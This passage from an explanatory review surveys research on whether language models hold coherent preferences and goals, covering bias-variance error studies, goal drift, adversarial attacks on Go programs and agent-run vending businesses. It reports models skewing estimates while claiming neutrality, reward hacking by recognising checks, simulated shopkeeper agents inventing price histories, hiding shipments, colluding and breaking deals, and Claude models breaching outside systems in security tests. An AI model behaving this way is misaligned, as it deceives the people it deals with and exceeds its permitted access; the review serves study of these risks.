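The models may not have believed the offer, as a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, pointed out. The author replied that harmful offers changed the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because a model trained to avoid anything dangerous might write worse when bioweapons come up, whether or not it thinks the sponsor exists.

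The effort request produced better writing, which suggests the models had not already been doing their best. An agent that doesn't mind effort should write the best essay it can whether it would save one panda or sixty, so the two essays would be equally good. If it wanted the pandas saved, it would have written the better essay without being asked. However, the effort request may have changed how the models interpreted the task, leading them to write longer, more elaborate essays that the judges happened to like. A similar request didn't raise scores at all on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming.

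The best explanation is that the models responded to the task and gave almost no weight to what would happen afterwards. Developers train them to carry out requests well, and that training need not connect the quality of an essay to the fate of pandas. A model like this could still be strongly directed towards finishing its task, but researchers would learn little about how it works from the utilities they measure by asking about pandas.

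Outcomes that a model dislikes may be an exception. In the pairs with the largest differences in utility, the preferred side had 57.3% of the wins. According to the forum post, this is because models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, so their result may not hold for those.

### Advice, refusals and estimates

Preferences have a clearer effect when a model gives advice. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 organisations and other entities, then tested the models in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations closely followed their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low. This is good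 evidence that the rankings carry over from one conversation to another, but asking a model which entity it prefers is very similar to asking which one to donate to.

The results were weaker when the models had to perform tasks for an entity's benefit. Slama and colleagues told the models that each correct answer on a reading test would help a user win money for a named entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even for the model with the strongest effect, the gap between the most and least preferred entities was only about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences, or that the preferences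 are only associations picked up from text.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found much larger effects when a model's answer directly determined the outcome. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet: if the estimate was above a threshold, money would go to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In half the cases, they swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. They measured bias as:

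bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates fell on the good side of the threshold. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they would ignore the bet, even as they revised their figures until the total crossed the threshold. The bias was about as strong or stronger when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so it doesn't depend on a serious moral cause.

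In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send some bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the best evidence so far that preferences can affect effort, and it seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks. The bitcoin recipient was part of the user's request, while the pandas in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment had nothing to do with the essay. Retrying a tool is also easier than working out how to improve an essay.

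Preferences also affect which tasks a model chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over a similar one without this drawback only about 14% of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. This supports the finding of Mazeika and colleagues, using choices that the models had to act on.

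Preferences that a model shows consistently in one setting may not accurately predict its behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the results of games involving money and the environment. The predictions were inaccurate even though the comparison covered only the final round, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The most consistent errors were about how much money the model itself would earn.

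### The same choice in different tasks

Models in use usually make choices in the middle of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. They gave five models the same pairs of options in a neutral setting and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

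The order of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if a model treats one life in region A as worth two in region B in a neutral setting, a change of that size would raise the rate to about five or lower it to about 0.8. Suppose the rate is five when the model writes a news article and two when it writes a school essay. It would give up four lives in B to save one in A when writing the article, and one life in A to save three in B when writing the essay. After both trades, it has lost one life in B and gained nothing. A perfect rational agent would use the same rate in both tasks.

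Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the output had much smaller effects than changing the task. Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare countries, both on taste, such as which has "better vibes", and on fact, such as life expectancy. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of these tests. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive to the task, and the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive. So the trend towards more consistent preferences in more capable models may apply only within a single setting.

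A model writing a video script may well be giving the opinions of a typical presenter while its own preferences stay the same. But if a model's choices follow whatever suits the current task, a utility function measured in a neutral setting isn't enough to predict them, and one also has to know the task.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of asking what a model prefers, we can ask how far its behaviour is directed at any goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a formal measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something if this helps us predict what it does. They imagine a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. To predict its movements, we assume that it chooses each action d with probability:

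P(d) = exp(β × EU(d)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′)), summed over all available actions d′

EU(d) is the expected utility of action d if the mouse wants cheese, and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues that goal. We pick the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, then measure how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives cheese an 80% chance, so the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements equally well.

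This measure sensibly gives a score of zero to Shah's robot, which twitches its arms at random, because no utility function predicts the twitches better than guessing. However, we have to know that the twitches are random. If we saw only one sequence and could choose any utility function afterwards, we could find one that fitted it perfectly. The measure therefore depends on limiting the utility functions we consider, or on watching the system many times.

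A system that tries hard but lacks ability will also score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but a single measurement was typically off by about 10%. Averaging nine measurements would reduce this to about 3%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when it had nothing else to do, then used this to calculate how tall its towers should be. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 16.2 cm, and its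 actual towers average 15.9 cm. The model has gained 0.9 cm over random out of a possible 1.2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

Most of the eight models tested scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait.

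These models are old now, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't test reasoning models properly because they kept inventing the results of their actions. They also point out that training may have taught the models to finish quickly, in which case a model that builds a tower hastily is pursuing a goal that the experiment didn't measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that a system might behave well because doing so helps it pursue a different goal. The paper therefore proposes examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

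### Keeping a goal over a long task

A perfect rational agent would also keep its goal for as long as a task lasts. Agents that gradually depart from the goal they were given show goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this with a simulated investment fund. The instructions told an agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions. They measured drift as:

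drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in green ones has a drift of 0.2. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under pressure, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 rounds.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini for the last 10 of 40 rounds and could see the record of its trades. Their instructions still told them to maximise profit, but many continued GPT-4o-mini's drift away from that goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a longer version, where the fund had to cut emissions for 32 rounds before switching to profit, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds of taking over. The others usually put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they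 had inherited. A test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the size of this effect depends heavily on the setting.

In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 rounds, replacing profit with low emissions as the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal when it could reason at length. Qwen3-235B continued the pattern of earlier trades, as it had when it took on GPT-4o-mini's drift. This is a simpler explanation than the resistance to new goals that Omohundro predicted, because a model protecting its original goal would not have taken on that drift.

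The newer models' resistance to direct pressure is progress, and it is consistent with the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the record of earlier work can influence what an agent pursues as much as its instructions do. This is a practical problem when one AI agent hands unfinished work to another.

### Training a stable character

Developers try to give models a character that holds across situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some training for this carries over well to situations unlike those in the training data. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour fell almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Giving the models documents that explained how Claude should behave and why also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved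 scores on that test, but separate audits showed no such improvement.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training that explains the reasons for good behaviour might generalise further than most training and still leave gaps. Developers therefore have to check whether training in one kind of situation also changes behaviour in others. This would be unnecessary if a single utility function guided everything a model did, because correcting that function once would change the model's behaviour in every task.

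## Experiments on whether errors are systematic or random

If a model perfectly optimised a single but wrong utility function, it would err in the same direction every time. For example, an agent that cared only about saving electricity would keep leaving machines switched off, whatever its task. An agent with no single goal might fail differently from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is systematic and how much is random. They later revised the paper after critics objected to its wording and conclusions.

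### A survey about intelligence and coherence

The idea goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the paper, proposed that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence grows. He argued that people, who seem to be the cleverest animals, constantly sabotage their own plans.

To test this, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, covering AI models, other organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, with one person doing two of these jobs. Those ranking coherence were asked to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself.

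Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. This is weak evidence, because the rankers disagreed widely about coherence, though they mostly agreed about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that a crow might look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of the crow's actions. The question also mixed having many goals with undermining oneself. Google has more goals than a thermostat and so looks less like a system with a single purpose, but it may not undermine itself more than a thermostat does.

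A less coherent agent can be more effective if it has more total capability. Sohl-Dickstein suggests calculating effective capability by multiplying an agent's total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 80% of 10 units has an effective capability of 8, while one that applies 30% of 100 units has 30. One reader similarly argued that the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organisations, would still gather resources and protect itself if it could do almost anything it wanted.

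### Bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, which researchers can measure without asking anyone's opinion. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's error is all bias, because its average answer is wrong and it never departs from that average. The second model's error is all variance, because its average answer is right but each individual answer misses. In general:

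error = bias² + variance

Here bias² is the squared distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

This share can rise while a model improves, as in the following example.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
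|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Later model | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |

The later model has half the variance of the earlier one and a quarter of the error. Its error-incoherence doubles only because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model passes with probability p, its total error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so the share of error from variance is p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%. With several tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that passes each of two tests half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%, while one that always passes the first and always fails the second has the same total error but an error-incoherence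 of zero.

### How the experiment worked

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. These reasoning models were current in the summer of 2025 but are old now. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times.

| Test | Task | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge | the probability the model gave to each option |
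| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems | which of the automatic checks the model's code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | questions about being shut down, accepting new training goals and similar matters | how often the model gave the answer labelled safe |

They also asked the safety questions without answer options. They had no answer key for this version and couldn't measure bias, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the replies varied.

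Attempts at the multiple-choice questions differed in the worked examples given before each question, as well as in the random sampling of the model's output. The variance on these questions therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt.

The main results for these questions use a logarithmic version of the formula. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives each a probability of 50% on every attempt. Its variance is zero, so all its error (0.69 in natural logarithms) counts as bias. A second model gives the right option 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next. Its average in this version is still 50%, so its bias is the same, but it also has a variance of 0.51, which makes its error-incoherence 42%. The first model's error is perfectly consistent because it doesn't know the answer, not because it is pursuing a wrong goal.

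### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. On software problems, it rose with the number of actions the model took. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

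Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To check, the researchers grouped the attempts at each question by whether they were longer or shorter than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer group.

This makes it unlikely that differences in difficulty between questions explain everything, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. One critic suggested that for many questions, a short argument could plausibly support only one answer, while a long argument could support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Uncertainty about the answer might also cause a model to write more.

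Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that length is the cause. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which allow longer reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors more variable, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. Unusually long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign of difficulty with the problem than a cause of variable errors. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help by giving models more chances to correct mistakes.

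### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, the researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors also became more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

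Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the cases where larger models were more incoherent. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

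Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence about intelligence show error-incoherence clearly rising with it. But those two are the survey and an experiment with very small networks, so the critic has the better case about language models. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They still hold that increasing model size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, and the results support that.

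Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes, but such mistakes may explain part of the improvement on easy questions. If a few keyed answers are wrong, a large model that gets nearly everything right will be marked wrong on those questions every time. Its remaining measured error would then be mostly bias, even though its answers were right.

### Averaging several attempts

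Averaging a model's answers from E independent attempts at a question reduces the variance to 1/E of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging up to 32 at a time. The table applies the rule to the two models in the earlier example.

| | Error from one attempt | Error averaged over 16 attempts | Error-incoherence after averaging |
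|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.20 | 0.125 | 4% |
| Later model | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 20% |

Averaging removes three-quarters of the later model's error but less than two-fifths of the earlier model's. The measure is useful in practice because it indicates whether repeated attempts will help. But they help only if no attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting a customer's records.

### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

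Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a network first learns the right objective or the ability to pursue it reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by moving a fixed distance downhill at every step. The bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict each step as a string of digits. The networks had 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own previous output as the next input.

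Larger networks followed the program's path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out a long series of steps towards it. If the same holds for advanced AI, a system that falls short of the ideal would more often pursue the right goal unreliably than pursue the wrong goal well.

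This is weak evidence about advanced AI. The critical essay points out that the small networks' bias comes from a lack of ability. A small network that gets stuck in the wrong place counts as biased, even though nothing suggests that was its goal. The experiment also gave the networks perfect examples of one simple goal, so it was unlikely to produce a capable optimiser with a different goal.

The variance also has a different meaning here, because it comes from the different starting points. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so repeating a run from the same point would give the same result. The original program always moves the same distance, so it keeps stepping past the lowest point and can't settle exactly on it. A perfect imitation would therefore also have a small remaining error, most of which would probably count as variance.

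### Are optimisers too rare to expect?

Hägele and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect inconsistent errors. The first concerns dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to a rule. Examples include a pendulum and a language model that adds one word after another. Hägele and colleagues say that systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems. Roughly, this means that a system picked at random would have no chance of optimising a fixed objective, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point on a board.

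The critical essay replies that the set of systems that write grammatical English also has measure zero, yet language models write it well because developers don't pick models at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work for every useful property, and that the question is which one will be missing when a system fails. That question is reasonable, but the rarity of optimisers doesn't help to answer it, because systems that pursue their developers' intended goal are at least as rare.

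The second reason is better. Small random errors build up over a long task unless the agent notices and corrects them, and it often can't undo its actions.

### What a high score means

The essay mainly criticises the word "incoherence", the original paper's name for its measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, though it almost never goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero. So we can't infer confusion from a high score or rationality from a low one.

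Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but still preferred the model with the tiny, variable error. If it ever pursued a goal nobody trained it to have, he argued, it probably wouldn't do so consistently over time or across many copies. This is some reassurance about dangers that need long planning or many copies working together, but much less about dangers that a single bad action could cause.

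The critic also worries about an AI that behaves well during testing because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, but this is true only once it starts to act on its goal. During testing, its only errors might be occasional random slips, so it would score high on error-incoherence.

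One participant in the discussion defended the paper's relevance. A common argument about AI risk is that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does, so it will competently pursue the wrong thing. Its failures should then be consistent, so finding mostly variable failures is evidence against the argument. However, the participant thought it was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

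*The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in its revised version. Neither term means preference coherence, which is about whether one utility function fits a model's choices. One of the researchers agreed that the original term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they study. This name covers only whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task, not how many errors it makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, and the team softened its claims about safety.

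### Repeated runs of newer agents

Later studies of AI agents compare many runs of the same task, though they don't split errors into bias and variance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 11 families of leading models and found that successful runs of a task tend to use tools in a similar way. When a model always failed a task, it usually took the same wrong path, which suggests that it lacked the ability. Its paths varied most on tasks it sometimes failed, where it drifted gradually from the successful approach instead of making one early mistake. This is consistent with random errors accumulating, provided that the randomness of each run is unrelated to anything else that affects success.

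We can estimate the balance between these two kinds of failure from METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed tasks contribute variance. If GPT-5 succeeded in half its attempts at those, the total error would be 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5 and the variance 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083, which gives an error-incoherence of about 17%. No other success rate on the mixed tasks would make it noticeably higher. Most of GPT-5's error on these tasks was therefore consistent, but the most likely reason is that some tasks were too hard for it.

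Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether one agent is better than another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few per cent of the text it wrote. The researchers estimated that detecting a two-percentage-point improvement in the success rate takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, as one would expect if the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

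### Telling a goal from a consistent mistake

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of checks, and the agent learns to write programs that recognise the checks and return the expected answers. The programs pass every check, but they consistently fail to do what users want. If training objectives are poor, Hägele and colleagues expect the second part of the bias to dominate as models become more capable. They believe their own tests were largely free of this problem, so their results provide little evidence about systems trained on the wrong objective.

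Variable errors don't show that a system lacks a goal. A strong chess player's occasional blunders may be random, but the player is still trying to win and usually does. Error-incoherence describes only a system's failures, so it leaves out what the system's successes show about its goal.

An agent can act differently on each attempt and still get the same result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from the consistency of its steps. An agent that keeps reaching one outcome by different routes is behaving as a goal-directed system would, especially if something blocked its usual route. Researchers could test the coding agent for this by hiding the checks so that its programs can no longer recognise them. If it then tried another way to get a pass, such as altering the software that records the results, that would be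 good evidence that it was pursuing a pass. If it kept writing programs that look for the hidden checks, its consistent error would look more like a habit.

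## Capable AI systems in games, business and security tests

A simple strategy that people can learn beats the best Go programs, even though these programs are far stronger than any human. Go is a favourable place to look for a capable system that nobody can exploit, because a Go program has one fixed goal and its opponents try to beat it in every game.

### A weak player that beats the best Go program

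KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to judge them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it. This attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

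The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture. Searching further helps KataGo, but not enough to reliably stop the attack.

| Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

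With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The strategy worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

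The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's preferences aren't circular, though, because it always prefers a win to a loss. It loses to the attacker because it can't always find the best move.

KataGo came out in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Until people used a computer to search for its mistakes, KataGo fitted Yudkowsky's prediction that a sufficiently capable system will look faultless to humans.

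### Defences against the attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds of training. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, for the December 2023 version of KataGo.

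| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers still capture rings, which differ in size and contents, but people find them all about equally easy to deal with. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. An attacker that used it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, though it did worse against deeper search.

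A program can be superhuman on average and still play terribly in the worst case, because its average depends on the positions that usually arise. If a mistake makes a program lose one in every 100,000 ordinary games, correcting it would raise the program's win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, so ordinary training does very little to remove it. But an opponent who knows how to provoke the mistake can exploit it in every game.

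The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps per move, but in only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. KataGo's network also stays fixed, so it can lose the same way a hundred times, whereas a general system might have a memory that could help it detect the pattern after two or three losses. But Go is unusually easy to defend, because it has clear rules and few legal moves. If great strength doesn't remove exploitable mistakes in Go, we shouldn't expect it to do so by itself in business or politics.

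### Talking a shopkeeper into losses

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Anthropic later wrote that Claude had once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and that mischievous staff had goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

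The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar experiment in its offices, with one agent running a vending kiosk and another acting as chief executive. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters also talked the kiosk agent into giving away its entire stock.

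The customers used ordinary persuasion rather than a money pump, a series of trades designed around circular preferences. Bales expected persuasion to be a much more common threat. A shopkeeper with perfectly consistent preferences could still believe a customer's false story about a discount.

Newer models run vending machines much better. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises Andon Labs' own account that the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and the wages of human staff. Other agents have thought up and started their own online businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one that sells same-day funeral programmes and had lost $503 after two sales,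 and one called Santa Picked Up that had lost $177 after four.

### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation that makes it easier to compare models. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and tries to end a simulated year with the largest possible bank balance. It has to manage stock, prices and daily fees, and Epoch AI notes that some suppliers are adversarial. The table combines the leaderboard with the September results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and gives each model's average balance over five or six runs.

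| Model | Developer | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

When Andon Labs began work on the original simulation in late 2024, models struggled to link several actions together. Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that someone had hacked its bank account, and it tried to contact the FBI. Models have improved greatly since then, though not with every release, as Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, and even GPT-6 Astra earned only about a quarter of that. A perfect rational agent with the same information should do at least as well as that strategy.

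The models came closer to the ideal in how hard they pursued profit. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to mislead suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Instrumental convergence predicts such attempts to control a rival's supplies, since control helps with making money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulations the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

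Models can also exploit each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They agreed on prices, but Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices.

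How far a model goes for profit seems to depend on its training as well as on the goal it has been given. The models that lied behaved as a pure profit-maximiser would when lying is profitable, but they had been told to make as much money as possible. Other models were more scrupulous under similar instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude and wrote that integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. Claude Opus 4.8 also refused, but in one example from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, its stated reason was that colluding was risky and probably against the rules.

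### Four break-ins during security tests

Security tests have produced more serious cases. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It later found a fourth incident and published a detailed study of the models' behaviour in September.

In each test, Anthropic gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to find a secret piece of information, called a flag, on a target machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment gave it access. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

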